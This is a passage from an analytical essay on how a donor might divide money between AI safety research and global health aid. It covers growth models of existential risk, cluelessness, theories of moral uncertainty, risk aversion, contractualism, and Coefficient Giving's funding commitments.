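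Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add to their model a government that can give up some consumption for safety. As in Aschenbrenner's earlier model, the government accepts new risks while people are poor and gives up consumption for safety once they are rich, so the hazard rate rises and then falls. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that some economists see in pollution.

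In this model, humanity has a chance of lasting survival only if each doubling of income adds less satisfaction than the one before. If every doubling adds the same amount, safety spending grows too slowly and a catastrophe is eventually certain.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites two trends that fit such models: the growing share of spending that goes to health and the sharp rise in research on alternative energy. Both suggest that richer societies buy more safety, though neither concerns extinction.

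In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year today and peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. They ask what would happen if technology jumped ahead by ten years. The jump removes a decade in which the hazard rate would have risen by 2 percent a year:

risk removed = 0.001 × (e^0.2 − 1) ÷ 0.02 ≈ 0.011

Bringing world progress forward by ten years raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, or 70 basis points, a relative increase of about 1.1 percent. That would be an enormous gain for any grant, but no donor can fund that much progress. Skipping one year at today's hazard rate adds about 6.5 basis points. To match the 0.3 basis points from the AI grant, $100 million of aid would have to bring all of the world's technology forward by about 17 days. At 2 percent growth, that means permanently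 raising annual world output by about $90 billion.

The model also describes progress in every technology at once, while aid mostly helps poor countries adopt existing technologies. Such adoption may be safer than progress at the frontier, but it may also do less to speed up safety spending in the countries that build the most dangerous technologies.

Thorstad's objection that the growth argument treats consumption as the source of risk applies to an earlier draft. The 2024 version attributes the danger to technology and claims to answer him, but it acknowledges other ways the result can fail. If safety measures improve at a fixed pace while dangerous technology speeds up, faster growth can reduce the chance of survival to zero. If the danger comes from inventing technologies rather than from having them, faster growth may raise total risk, lower it or leave it unchanged. The result also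 depends on governments choosing safety policy well, at least eventually.

A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* thought the argument might fail if the coming peak is very high, as it could be with AI. The commenter also said that people worried about existential risk mostly try to raise the share of resources spent on safety, which could flatten the peak without slowing growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner likewise support targeted safety measures that do little harm to general progress. In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high, and that faster growth up to that rate makes people both richer and safer.

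### Cluelessness about long-run effects

A health grant's side effect on existential risk could outweigh its intended benefit, even if that effect were far too small to rival the effect of AI research. At $100 per healthy life-year, the donor's $100 million buys a million healthy life-years. If existential risk stays at 20 percent per century, a basis point of risk is worth 410 million. The grant would therefore do more harm than good if it raised existential risk by more than about 0.0024 basis points, or roughly one chance in four million, which is too small a change for any study of a health programme to detect.

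Hilary Greaves, MacAskill's co-author on strong longtermism, calls this kind of problem cluelessness and distinguishes a simple form from a complex one. In the simple form, the donor might stop to give someone directions, which may change when that person's children are conceived, and so who lives in every later generation. One of those people might start a war or prevent one. The donor has no more reason to expect one outcome than the other, so she can reasonably treat them as cancelling out.

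In the complex form, she has reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. Saving children may enlarge the population or lead parents to have fewer children. Growth may pay for safety or speed up dangerous inventions. If she ignores these effects, she is in effect assuming that they average out to zero, which she has no particular reason to believe.

Work on existential risk faces the same difficulty, since a safety grant might draw more people into building AI. To compare the two, suppose the health grant also shifts existential risk by 0.05 basis points, and the donor can only narrow the chance that the shift helps to between 45 and 55 percent. The AI grant shifts risk by 0.3 basis points, and she puts the chance that it helps between 45 and 80 percent. These invented figures give the following ranges in healthy life-years, before any correction for timing.

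| $100 million grant | Counting only people alive now | Counting all generations |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.9 to 1.1 million | −1.1 to 3.1 million |
| AI safety | −0.8 to 4.9 million | −12 to 74 million |

Cluelessness therefore affects the two causes unequally. If only people alive now count, the health grant is good across the whole range, while the AI grant may be harmful. The health grant loses this advantage if all generations count, because its measured benefit is smaller than the uncertainty about its side effects. Trials showing that it works are then not enough reason for her to prefer it, because they measured only a small part of what matters to her.

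A donor who is willing to settle on single probabilities can still choose between the two grants. At the midpoints of her ranges, the health grant is worth 1 million healthy life-years and the AI grant about 31 million. If she counts all generations and expects the health grant's side effects to cancel out, the AI grant is worth more whenever she is more than about 50.4 percent confident that it helps. If she thinks any single probability would be arbitrary, she can't rank the two. She could instead look for work with fewer ways to backfire, such as searching for asteroids, but that work removes far less risk per dollar.

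## Deciding when moral views share no common scale

The donor could settle every question about costs and long-run effects and still not know which moral view is right. Suppose she has 40 percent credence in one view, meaning she thinks it has a 40 percent chance of being correct, and 60 percent credence in another. On the first view, a dollar of existential risk reduction does 1,000 times as much good as a dollar of aid. On the second, a dollar of aid does 10 times as much good as a dollar of risk reduction.

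This section calls the first view in her case the long-term view and the second the present view. People who hold these two views could agree about all the facts. If reducing existential risk by one basis point costs $40 billion, aid saves about 11 times as many lives per dollar as risk reduction when only people alive now count. When the 10¹⁴ future lives in Greaves and MacAskill's most restricted estimate also count, risk reduction saves about 1,100 times as many lives per dollar as aid.

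### Putting both views on one scale

For each option, she could multiply the good it does on each view by her credence in that view, add the results, and then choose the option with the highest total. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend this rule in *Moral Uncertainty*. It treats doubt about morality the way most analysts treat doubt about facts. But the rule needs both views' numbers on one scale, and so far she has only a ratio from each. The next table shows the expected good per dollar under four ways of matching the scales.

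| What counts the same on both views | Risk reduction | Aid | Where all the money goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dollar of aid | 400 | 1 | Risk reduction |
| A dollar of the cause each view rates lower | 401 | 6.4 | Risk reduction |
| A dollar of risk reduction | 1 | 6 | Aid |
| The gap between the two causes | 0.4 | 0.6 | Aid |

In the first row, aid is worth 1 on both views, so risk reduction is worth 1,000 on the long-term view and 0.1 on the present view. Its expected value is 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 0.1, or about 400. Risk reduction would still win if her credence in the long-term view were only 0.1 percent. In the third row, risk reduction has the same value on both views, and aid wins because it is worth 10 times as much as risk reduction on the present view.

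If the two views differ only about whether future people count, the first row is the natural choice, because a child's death today is equally bad on both. It is less natural if they differ about what morality is for. Someone might accept the long-term view because she wants the world to contain as much good as possible, and the present view because she thinks people owe help to those they could meet. Neither view then implies that a dollar of aid has the same value on both.

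Making the gaps equal, as in the last row, avoids that problem but can let options that nobody would choose affect the result. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes a grantmaker who is unsure whether animals count and can fund cash transfers, a vegan leaflet campaign, or the eradication of a local disease that harms people and some animals. If he gives both views equal credence and scales them so that their scores have the same range, eradication ranks first. If he then receives a fourth application, for migraine research that would inject huge numbers of rats with random chemicals, cash transfers rank first, because the new option scores so badly on the view that counts animals that it widens that view's range. He can prevent this by measuring the range only among options that no other option beats on both views.

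The best argument for maximising expected value is that it takes stakes into account. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd describes a choice between three options. The first scores 10 on a view with 51 percent credence and −10 on a view with 49 percent, the second scores 9 on both, and the third scores −10 and 10. Their expected values are 0.2, 9 and −0.2, so maximising expected value favours the second option by a wide margin.

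### Following one view or splitting the money

The donor could instead act on the view she finds most credible, which needs no common scale and here means giving all $100 million to aid. But she would choose aid even if her credence in that view were only 51 percent and vastly more were at stake on the other view. In Lloyd's example, following this rule means choosing the first option, which has a 49 percent chance of being terrible.

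The rule also depends on how she counts views. Suppose her 60 percent consists of 30 percent in a view that ignores future people and 30 percent in one that heavily discounts their welfare. The single view she finds most credible is now the long-term one, so all the money moves to risk reduction, even though she hasn't changed her mind. She could fix this by adding up her credence in all the views that favour each cause. Aid would again get everything, but the amount at stake under each view would still make no difference.

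Many people in her position would be inclined to give $40 million to risk reduction and $60 million to aid. Lloyd considers a donor with the same credences choosing between global health and helping future generations by fighting climate change. On each view, the favoured cause is five times as valuable as the other. Maximising expected value would send all of that donor's money to health, as would following the most credible view. Lloyd thinks the donor should split the money 60 to 40, and proposes a theory of moral uncertainty that supports this.

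Splitting the budget in proportion to credence requires no common scale, and dividing one view into two versions doesn't change the allocation. The method's main fault is that it ignores stakes. The donor would give $40 million to risk reduction whether it was 1,000 times as valuable as aid on the long-term view or only twice as valuable.

The urge to split may also be a bias. Investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their savings in bonds, while similar investors offered four stock funds and one bond fund often put four-fifths in stocks. Lloyd answers that his intuition about splitting between moral views survives reflection much better than any intuition he has about splitting money under uncertainty about facts.

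### Bargaining between views

A third approach is to imagine that each view has a representative who negotiates over the money. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, examines a version in which each representative starts with a share of the donor's resources proportional to the donor's credence in that view. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a parliament in which 40 of every 100 delegates would speak for the donor's long-term view. They favour proportional chances voting, where an option with 40 percent of the votes has a 40 percent chance of winning. The majority can't ignore the minority under this system, so both sides have a reason to make deals.

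Greaves and Cotton-Barratt work out the mathematics of one such model, which uses the Nash bargaining solution from economics. The donor chooses the option that maximises:

(value on view 1 − fallback 1)^credence 1 × (value on view 2 − fallback 2)^credence 2

The fallback is what each side gets if they fail to agree. Let x be the share of the budget that goes to risk reduction, and let the fallback be the worst result each view could get. The donor then maximises:

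(999x)^0.4 × (9(1 − x))^0.6

The 999 and the 9 multiply every option's score by the same factor, so they don't affect which option is best. The score is highest at x = 0.4, which gives the same $40 million and $60 million as a split by credence.

The result depends on the fallback, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find no fact that settles what the fallback should be, since moral views don't really negotiate. If nobody gets a grant when the views fail to agree, risk reduction receives about $44 million. If the donor instead keeps giving everything to aid, as she may always have done, risk reduction receives nothing, because any change is a loss on the present view.

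Bargaining works best when a compromise exists. For example, a disease surveillance programme might score 700 per dollar on the long-term view, where AI research scores 1,000, and 7 on the present view, where malaria nets score 10. Splitting the money between AI research and nets achieves 40 percent of the possible good on the long-term view and 64 percent on the present view. Spending it all on surveillance achieves 70 percent on both, and the bargaining model recommends this when the worst results are the fallback. A donor who instead maximised expected value, with aid as the common unit, would still give everything to AI research, which scores about 400 per dollar against 280 for surveillance.

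The main fault of bargaining between moral views is that the answer depends on which choices are considered together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who is equally torn between a utilitarian and a common-sense view. She must give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk, and must also either kill one person or let two die. The donation is the more important choice on the utilitarian view, and the killing is the more important one on the common-sense view. If she bargains over each choice separately, she should toss a coin for each. If she bargains over them together, she should fund extinction risk reduction and refuse to kill. In principle she should consider all the choices of her life together, but nobody can do that.

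Under the model, a lottery that gives the whole budget to risk reduction with a 40 percent chance, and otherwise to near-term problems, is also as good as giving risk reduction a 40 percent share. Most people who want to split their money would not be equally happy to gamble it. In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively ranked their model below maximizing expected value after equalizing the spread of each view's values. By the time they published the model in 2023, they considered the choice open.

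### Worldview diversification

Coefficient Giving divides its money among worldviews, which its *Worldview Diversification* defines as combinations of moral assumptions and beliefs about facts and how to achieve change. It currently uses four: one that seeks measurable gains in health and wellbeing, one focused on global catastrophic risks, one focused on scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals.

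Coefficient Giving considers comparing worldviews in a single unit, such as the value of saving a life today, but rejects the idea. It argues that people with different worldviews disagree about what kind of thing matters as well as how much it matters. For example, someone whose morality rests on bonds between people living now isn't just placing a low value on welfare millions of years away. If no neutral scale exists, nobody can use it to show that one worldview deserves all the money. Coefficient Giving therefore generally allocates funds according to how credible or well supported it finds each worldview overall.

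Coefficient Giving acknowledges that this stance is controversial, that it has no precise formula for the shares, and that it will fail to maximise impact by any single standard. It also sees a case against diversifying at all, because a philanthropist can't go bankrupt and so lacks an investor's main reason to hedge. Smaller donors, and those more confident in one worldview, may do better to choose a single area.

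Coefficient Giving argues that even with a common scale, diminishing returns can justify diversifying, since the best opportunities in each worldview run out. This argument is weak when the gap is large. If the donor uses aid as her common unit, she should give nothing to aid until the return on risk reduction has fallen to about a four-hundredth of its starting level. Coefficient Giving also values being able to shift direction quickly if its views change, and finds that work in one field teaches it things it can use in another.

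Another defence rests on an imagined agreement between people who don't yet know which of them will control a fortune. Suppose ten people with different values have equal chances of getting it, and that a tenth of the fortune would do 1 unit of good for any of their causes, while the whole fortune would do 2. Without an agreement, each person can expect 0.1 × 2, or 0.2 units of good for her own cause. If they agree to share equally, each can count on 1 unit. But the donor already knows that she controls the money, so she needs a reason to be bound by an agreement she never made.

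Even a fixed split implies an exchange rate between her two goals. Suppose a basis point costs $40 billion this year and $4 billion next year, while a healthy life-year costs $100 in both. If she has $100 million a year and always gives 40% to risk reduction and 60% to aid, she buys 1.2 million healthy life-years and 0.011 basis points over the two years. If she instead gives everything to aid this year, then $80 million to risk reduction and $20 million to aid next year, she buys the same number of healthy life-years and 0.02 basis points. The second plan is better on the long-term view and just as good on the present view, so her fixed split wasted money. By keeping the split fixed, she acted as if a basis point were worth ten times as many healthy life-years this year as next. A defender of diversification can reply that she should let the representatives of her views trade across years,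 but then the shares are no longer fixed.

Richard Yetter-Chappell supports diversifying across worldviews but thinks the worldviews are badly defined. He criticised an older set in which one worldview covered help for people alive now and another extended that help to animals. He argued that someone who simply wants to reduce suffering today has no good reason to leave animals out, so the first worldview has no firm foundation. He proposed three categories instead: reducing suffering, reliably increasing what humanity can do, and pursuing projects that are unlikely to succeed but would do enormous good if they did. Health aid would belong to the second because healthy people contribute to the world around them.

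Rohin Shah objected that health funders would then favour people with better prospects of contributing over the extremely poor, and might spend more on raising birth rates. Yetter-Chappell answered that the cost of saving a life varies more than people's likely contributions do, so poor countries would probably still come first. Another commenter thought people pay for malaria nets mainly because they value saving a human life for its own sake, and that Yetter-Chappell had missed this.

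Coefficient Giving's current description partly answers the criticism, because it defines the health worldview by its demand for evidence and feedback rather than by its exclusion of animals. But before the donor could assign credences to Yetter-Chappell's categories, she would have to answer different questions: how far to trust estimates for long shots, and how much saving lives improves the future.

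### Tiny chances of vast value

Suppose aid is the common unit and, on the long-term view, risk reduction is a trillion times as valuable as aid. A credence of just over one in a trillion in that view would then be enough for risk reduction to win. Philosophers call a rule fanatical if it lets a tiny chance of vast value decide everything. The same problem arises outside extinction risk. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects feel nothing. But about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, more than a billion for every person, so she devotes nearly all her time and money to them.

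Bargaining is more resistant to domination by improbable views with high stakes. If the fallback when bargaining fails is the worst result for each view, a view with a one-in-a-trillion credence gets a trillionth of the budget, however much is at stake. But other fallbacks can give an improbable view the whole budget, because they can leave its rival in a weak bargaining position.

Rejecting fanaticism also has an unwelcome consequence. Suppose someone can save one person for certain. She can trade this for a chance to save ten times as many people, with a probability 1 percent lower than before, and she is then offered the same trade repeatedly. Each trade looks excellent, but after 2,300 of them, her chance of saving anyone is about one in 11 billion. To avoid this, she has to refuse some trade that offers ten times the benefit at almost the same probability. Beckstead calls such a refusal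 timid and argues that every theory that avoids fanaticism requires it.

Some philosophers avoid this problem by putting an upper limit on value, and others by treating very small probabilities as zero. The result of the second solution depends on whether the donor treats her giving as one choice or many. She estimated earlier that her $100 million AI grant lowers the risk of extinction by 3 in 100,000. If she ignores any probability below one in a million, she still counts that grant's effect. But if she splits it into a hundred grants of $1 million, each lowers the risk by 3 in 10 million, and she ignores the effect of every one.

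### How aversion to risk changes the ranking

A donor can also give extra weight to bad results without ignoring any probability. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* offers a choice between a 99 percent chance of saving 10 people and a 1 percent chance of saving 1,200. The second saves more people in expectation, 12 against 9.9, but many people prefer the first. The report distinguishes three attitudes to risk. A donor may dislike the chance that her money achieves nothing or does harm, distrust options whose probabilities are unclear, or want above all to avoid the worst states of the world.

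In a companion study, Rethink Priorities compared bed nets from the Against Malaria Foundation with twelve hypothetical projects to reduce existential risk, each costing $100 million. It counted only people living in the next 120 to 180 years. The table gives results for four of the options in healthy life-years per $1,000. The figures that allow for risk aversion are approximate because the study summarises them on a logarithmic scale. The two figures in the second column come from different models of the same attitude to risk.

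| Project | No risk aversion | Averse to making no difference or doing harm | Averse to unclear probabilities | Averse to the worst outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to work, 10% chance that any effect is harmful | 374 | 0 and 60 | 250 | 50 |
| Likely to have an effect, 45% chance that it is harmful | 422 | −130 and −100 | 160 | 60 |
| Long shot, 80% chance of no effect, 45% chance that any effect is harmful | 806 | −500 and −500 | −400 | 130 |
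| Malaria nets | 19 | 20 and 16 | 16 | 20 |

The first two projects cost about $310 million and $290 million per basis point, close to the donor's $333 million for AI research. Without risk aversion, both beat nets by a factor of about 20. If she is even slightly averse to doing harm with her own money, the second becomes worse than doing nothing. The first may still beat nets or be worth almost nothing, depending on the model. The long shot has the highest expected value in the table but does worst in three of the four risk-averse results.

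Even a little of this aversion can change which projects a donor should fund. A donor who ignores risk will prefer any chance above 1 percent of saving 1,000 people to saving 10 for certain. Rethink Priorities found that, under one model, a donor who requires at least a 3 percent chance to take that gamble should not fund any of the existential risk projects in its first study.

In Rethink Priorities' summary figures, wanting to avoid the worst outcomes shrinks these projects' lead over nets from about 20 times to about 3, although it should favour work against extinction and Rethink Priorities says that it does. Campaigns to free hens from cages hold up better than any of the four, at roughly 600 to 1,300 under every attitude to risk, but only if hens matter about as much as Rethink Priorities estimates.

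The study stipulates the odds for all the existential risk projects and assumes that each does more good than harm in expectation. It also assumes that a harmful project raises risk by no more than a successful one lowers it. Both assumptions favour these projects.

Aversion to making no difference is hard to defend for a donor who cares only about what happens to people, and it can produce predictably worse results for a group. If 100,000 donors each take a 99 percent chance of saving 10 people, they will save about 990,000. If they each take an independent 1 percent chance of saving 1,200, they will almost certainly save more, about 1.2 million. But grants to reduce extinction risk don't average out like this because they all concern the same world, so even thousands of donors could find that none of their grants made any difference.

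*Better difference-making views* also raises the problem that a donor who gives extra weight to harm she causes may end up doing nothing, because nearly every grant could backfire in some way. *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* concludes only that aversion to risk or to unclear probabilities can be a good reason to give to several charities. If two charities each have an independent 50 percent chance of success, giving to both raises the chance of helping someone from 50 to 75 percent. Rethink Priorities finds no decisive argument for any one attitude to risk and now calculates results under several.

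### Contractualism and the claims of individuals

All the rules so far let small benefits to many people add up. Contractualism, a moral theory that T. M. Scanlon set out in 1998, limits this. According to Scanlon, an act is wrong if the person who does it couldn't justify it to each person it affects. In his best-known example, a technician in a television transmitter room is getting painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt the World Cup final for ten minutes. Scanlon would rescue him no matter how many millions are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint as serious as the technician's.

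Rethink Priorities uses this theory to argue for malaria nets in three steps. First, a few people's claims to avoid grave harm outweigh any number of claims to avoid comparatively tiny harms. Second, a few people's claims to avoid a high risk of harm likewise outweigh any number of claims to avoid comparatively tiny risks. Suppose Amy has a 50 percent chance of dying within the hour and 200 other people each have a 1 percent chance. A rescuer who can help only Amy or the 200 should probably help Amy, even though helping the others would prevent two expected deaths instead of half of one. Third, aid lowers some people's risk of death by much more than existential risk work lowers anyone's.

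GiveWell's figures for malaria medicine in Nigeria imply about one life saved for every 500 children who receive it, so each child's risk of dying falls by about 0.2 percentage points. By the donor's earlier estimate, $100 million of AI research lowers everyone's risk by 0.003 percentage points. A child's claim to the medicine is therefore about 67 times as strong as anyone's claim to the research, whereas Amy's claim was 50 times as strong as each of the others'. The research would save about 246,000 people alive today in expectation and the medicine about 33,000, but a contractualist can still choose the medicine.

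According to Rethink Priorities, future people don't change this result because any particular future person is so unlikely to exist. A man produces about 2 trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman has about 350,000 eggs, so even two known parents are very unlikely to have one specific child. This argument seems to prove too much, since someone who plants a bomb with a thousand-year timer surely wrongs the people it kills, even though each of them was once extremely unlikely to exist.

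Rethink Priorities concedes that AI safety would beat aid if the danger were high enough, came soon enough to threaten people alive now, and could be reduced effectively enough by research. To give each person a claim as strong as the Nigerian child's, $100 million would have to lower the risk by 0.2 percentage points, or $5 million per basis point. Sempere's guesses imply that past AI safety research cost about $7 million per basis point on average. If new research cost the same, the claims would be of similar strength, and most contractualists would then let the number of people on each side count. At $333 million per basis point, the claims for AI safety would be far weaker than the child's.

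The strength of a claim also depends on how the donor describes her choice. Suppose 100 million children are at risk and she hasn't yet decided which of them will get the medicine. Each child's risk then falls by only 0.033 points, and each child's claim is 11 times, rather than 67 times, as strong as anyone's claim to the AI research, even though the same number of children survive.

Another reply is that all 201 people in Amy's case would have agreed to help the 200 before they knew their own risks, because helping Amy lowers each person's chance of dying by about a quarter of a percentage point, while helping the 200 lowers it by a full point. A contractualist can answer that Amy does know her risk, and that an agreement she might have made in ignorance does not justify the choice to her now.

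These calculations weigh people's claims by their prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed, whereas Scanlon himself weighs them by what actually happens to people. Rethink Priorities prefers using prospects partly because this makes it easier to justify mass vaccination, which improves everyone's prospects but seriously harms a few people. Other work using Scanlon's version reaches the same conclusion about existential risk.

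Fates worse than death are harder to rank under contractualism. If research could cut one person's chance of 50 years of torture from 0.02 to 0.01 percent, her claim might outweigh that of someone whose chance of dying could fall from 20 to 10 percent. Preventing a future of extreme suffering could then take priority over providing malaria nets. Rethink Priorities answers that such futures are probably very unlikely, and that a contractualist may have reason to disregard extremely small probabilities.

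### Justice and urgency

Some people think they owe aid as a matter of justice, for example because their country grew rich by exploiting others. On this view, a donor who funds AI safety instead is like a debtor who gives the money he owes to a good cause. The argument depends on who caused the harm, so it doesn't support all aid equally, and it may favour people who are less badly off than others the donor could help.

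To test whether justice takes priority, Rethink Priorities uses the case of Bill, who has maliciously broken Ann's window. He can repair it or save a stranger from an agonising death, and he should clearly save the stranger. A debt can therefore give way to greater need. Rethink Priorities uses the same reasoning to doubt that claims to reparations for slavery, or the claims of homeless people in the donor's own rich country, outweigh those of a child who will die of malaria without help. Bill's case doesn't show that a debt gives way to a tiny reduction in everyone's risk.

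Urgency also favours aid if work on existential risk could wait a year without loss. A child who will die this rainy season can't wait for next year's budget, so the donor should pay for the medicine first. But if dangerous AI may arrive within a few years, the research can't wait either. By urgency, someone may instead mean that very poor people should come first because they have had the least. If the donor counts benefits to them double, the long-term view's ratio falls only from 1,000 to 500.

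Contractualism's refusal to add up small claims matters far more, and it creates a difficulty for a donor who gives the view some credence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model and the usual method of maximising expected value across views both assume that every view ranks gambles by expected value, which contractualism may not do. She can still split the money by credence, because that requires only her credence in each view and the cause that the view favours.

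## Dividing a limited budget between the two

A donor who splits her money in proportion to her confidence in each moral view already knows how much to give each cause. If she instead uses an exchange rate to compare the good done by the two causes, she should divide the money so that the last dollar given to each does the same amount of good. Economists call this equalising marginal returns.

### A worked example with logarithmic returns

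A common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, so that every doubling of spending adds the same amount of good. Suppose the donor is the only funder of both causes. At any equal level of spending, the next dollar does 10 times as much good in existential risk reduction as it does in near-term work. If she spends x on risk reduction and y on near-term problems, then:

good done = 10 × ln(x) + ln(y)

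The next dollar adds 10 ÷ x if it goes to risk reduction and 1 ÷ y if it goes to near-term problems. These are equal when x is 10 times y, so out of $100 million she should give about $90.9 million to risk reduction and $9.1 million to near-term problems. If risk reduction started 1,000 times as valuable instead of 10, near-term problems would get about $100,000.

The best split depends heavily on how fast returns fall as spending grows. If spending had to quadruple before the next dollar did half as much good, a tenfold advantage would justify a split of 99 to 1. If doubling spending cut the good done by the next dollar to a quarter, the same advantage would justify a split of 76 to 24. There is little evidence on how fast returns fall for existential risk.

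The logarithmic formula also makes the first dollar given to any cause infinitely valuable, which is why it always allocates some money to both. In reality, that dollar has finite value, so the example can't show that every cause should get a share of the budget.

### Money that other people already spend

Almost no donor is the only funder. The good done by the next dollar depends on the total that everyone spends on each cause, which a small donor barely changes. Suppose the tenfold advantage still applies at equal spending, and other funders already spend an invented $2 billion on risk reduction and $400 million on a group of health programmes. The next dollar then does twice as much good in risk reduction as in health. This remains nearly true after the donor has spent her whole $100 million, so she should give all of it to risk reduction.

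If other funders spent $5 billion on risk reduction, the next dollar would do more good in health, so the funder should give everything to health, even though she considers risk reduction the better cause when both receive equal funding. The table shows what share of the budget should go to risk reduction in each case.

| Funder's budget | Others spend $2 billion on risk reduction | Others spend $5 billion on risk reduction |
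|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 100% | 0% |
| $1 billion | 100% | 82% |
| $5 billion | 95% | 89% |
| $20 billion | 92% | 90% |

A very large funder splits its money because it would otherwise use up the best opportunities in one cause. Its split approaches that of a sole funder, with 91 percent for risk reduction and 9 percent for near-term problems. A small donor does less good by splitting, but the loss is not always large. In the first case, dividing $100 million 91 to 9 does about 4 percent less good than giving it all to risk reduction, and dividing it equally does about 25 percent less.

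Other funders may also react to what the donor gives. Suppose one large funder adjusts its grants to keep total spending at 10 to 1 in favor of risk reduction. If she gives $100 million to health, the large funder moves about $91 million from health to risk reduction. If she gives it to risk reduction instead, the funder moves about $9 million from risk reduction to health. The totals are the same either way, so her choice of cause makes no difference.

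Real funders also react, though less completely. GiveWell raised $307 million in 2024 from sources other than Coefficient Giving, well below its median projection of $421 million. Coefficient Giving cites the shortfall as a minor reason it expected GiveWell's next-best grants to meet Coefficient Giving's own funding bar in 2026. A large gift to GiveWell from someone else could therefore lead Coefficient Giving to spend more on its other health work. There is less reason to expect the money to reach AI safety, because Coefficient Giving doesn't judge health and AI grants by a common standard.

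### How Coefficient Giving divides its money

In 2018, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) expected to recommend that at least half of its available capital go to long-term causes and about 10 percent to "straightforward charity", which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations. It thought that reducing global catastrophic risks was among the most promising long-term work. Moskovitz and Tuna, who fund the foundation Good Ventures, would make the final decision. Each worldview would have its own pool of money and its own standard for grants.

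Money could still move between the pools for an exceptional opportunity. Open Philanthropy imagined a funder who thinks a dollar spent on campaigns for cage-free hens does as much good as improving 5 human life-years, while GiveWell's charities improve one life-year for $500. The funder then finds a treatment for a rare disease that would improve 2 million life-years for $1 million. The treatment would do 1,000 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's charities, but less than half as much as the hen campaigns. A funder who compared all grants on a single scale would turn it down. Open Philanthropy's principle was that a funder should give up a modest amount of ordinary good under one worldview when it can gain a huge and unusual amount under another plausible one.

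So far, the largest share of Tuna and Moskovitz's giving has gone to global health, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. The 2018 forecast could still come true, because it was about capital, much of which they haven't yet given away. The next table shows Coefficient Giving's recent commitments in three areas. The first two GiveWell figures are the yearly average of a three-year commitment.

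| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |
| GiveWell's recommendations | About $100 million | About $100 million | $1 billion |

AI safety and biosecurity together received about four times as much as GiveWell's recommendations in 2025, but the two are nearly equal in 2026. The table omits Coefficient Giving's other health grants and its work on science, economic growth and farm animals, so catastrophic risks may well receive less than half of the 2026 total.

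In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its *Request for proposals biosecurity* had forecast more than $100 million for biosecurity in 2026, and the team passed that figure months before the year ended.

### The funding bar within global health

Within global health, Coefficient Giving tries to equalise marginal returns, and it states its funding bar as a multiple. Each dollar of a 1,000x grant does as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. For health work, this means saving a healthy life-year for $100. The bar was around 1,000x in 2022 and rose to about 2,100x in 2023, when assets fell and better opportunities turned up. It was still about 2,000x in December 2025, when Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million for GiveWell's 2026 recommendations. In July 2026, it lowered the bar to about 1,000x and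 raised the GiveWell commitment to $1 billion.

Coefficient Giving estimates that its new bar is about 4.5 times GiveWell's cash benchmark, while GiveWell's own bar is 6 times that benchmark. If these figures are right, the weakest grant GiveWell makes does a third more good per dollar than the weakest health grant Coefficient Giving makes itself. Moving money to GiveWell would then help more people with the same budget, which is Coefficient Giving's main stated reason for choosing GiveWell. If GiveWell doesn't lower its bar, Coefficient Giving will consider raising its own or sending GiveWell still more. But the conversion between the two scales is rough. A revision before the December decision made GiveWell's grants look 44 percent better, which is more than the remaining gap of about a third.

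When Coefficient Giving lowers its bar, a disproportionate amount of the new money goes to GiveWell, partly because GiveWell has many other donors. Suppose those donors give $307 million a year, as they did in 2024, and Coefficient Giving adds $175 million, for a total of $482 million. With logarithmic returns, halving the bar means the total should double to $964 million. If the other donors' giving stays the same, Coefficient Giving has to give $657 million, almost four times as much as before. In a field where it was the only funder, its spending would double. The actual increase was larger than this model implies, and Coefficient Giving thinks this is partly because programmes that deliver nets and vaccines can expand more easily than research or advocacy.

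Coefficient Giving publishes no comparable funding bar for AI safety or biosecurity, and it doesn't claim that its last dollar there does as much good as its last dollar in health. The way it divides its money still implies an exchange rate between existential risk reduction and healthy life-years. If its weakest AI grants reduced existential risk at the donor's estimate of $333 million per basis point, it would be acting as if a basis point were worth 3.3 million healthy life-years. This inference fails if something other than money limits the AI budget, and Coefficient Giving says its main constraint there is staff time. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year.

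### Objections to the $1 billion

Some critics thought Coefficient Giving's $1 billion would do more good over ten years in fields such as AI and biosecurity. The usual reply is that the money isn't being taken from those fields, since Coefficient Giving is increasing its AI, biosecurity and farm animal budgets at the same time. One critic became much less opposed after hearing this.

The answer is only partly convincing, because the fortune is large but finite. Forbes India estimated that Moskovitz held about $11 billion himself and Good Ventures held $10 billion, with some more in other charitable accounts. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving called its increase a one-off surge. But in November, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid 2026) announced $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core grants in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria over 2027 and 2028.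 That brings the three-year total to $4.5 billion, about a fifth of the $21 billion Forbes India counted. Money spent on health now can't go to AI safety in 2029, even if it wouldn't have gone there this year.

Whether that is a mistake depends on what additional money could buy in the other fields. If AI safety already receives $1 billion a year at $333 million per basis point, and returns are logarithmic, a second billion would raise the cost of the last basis point to $667 million. A critic would then want the whole second billion to go to AI safety only if they valued a basis point at more than 6.7 million healthy life-years. They might also doubt that the field could hire enough people to spend it.

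### When to spend sooner

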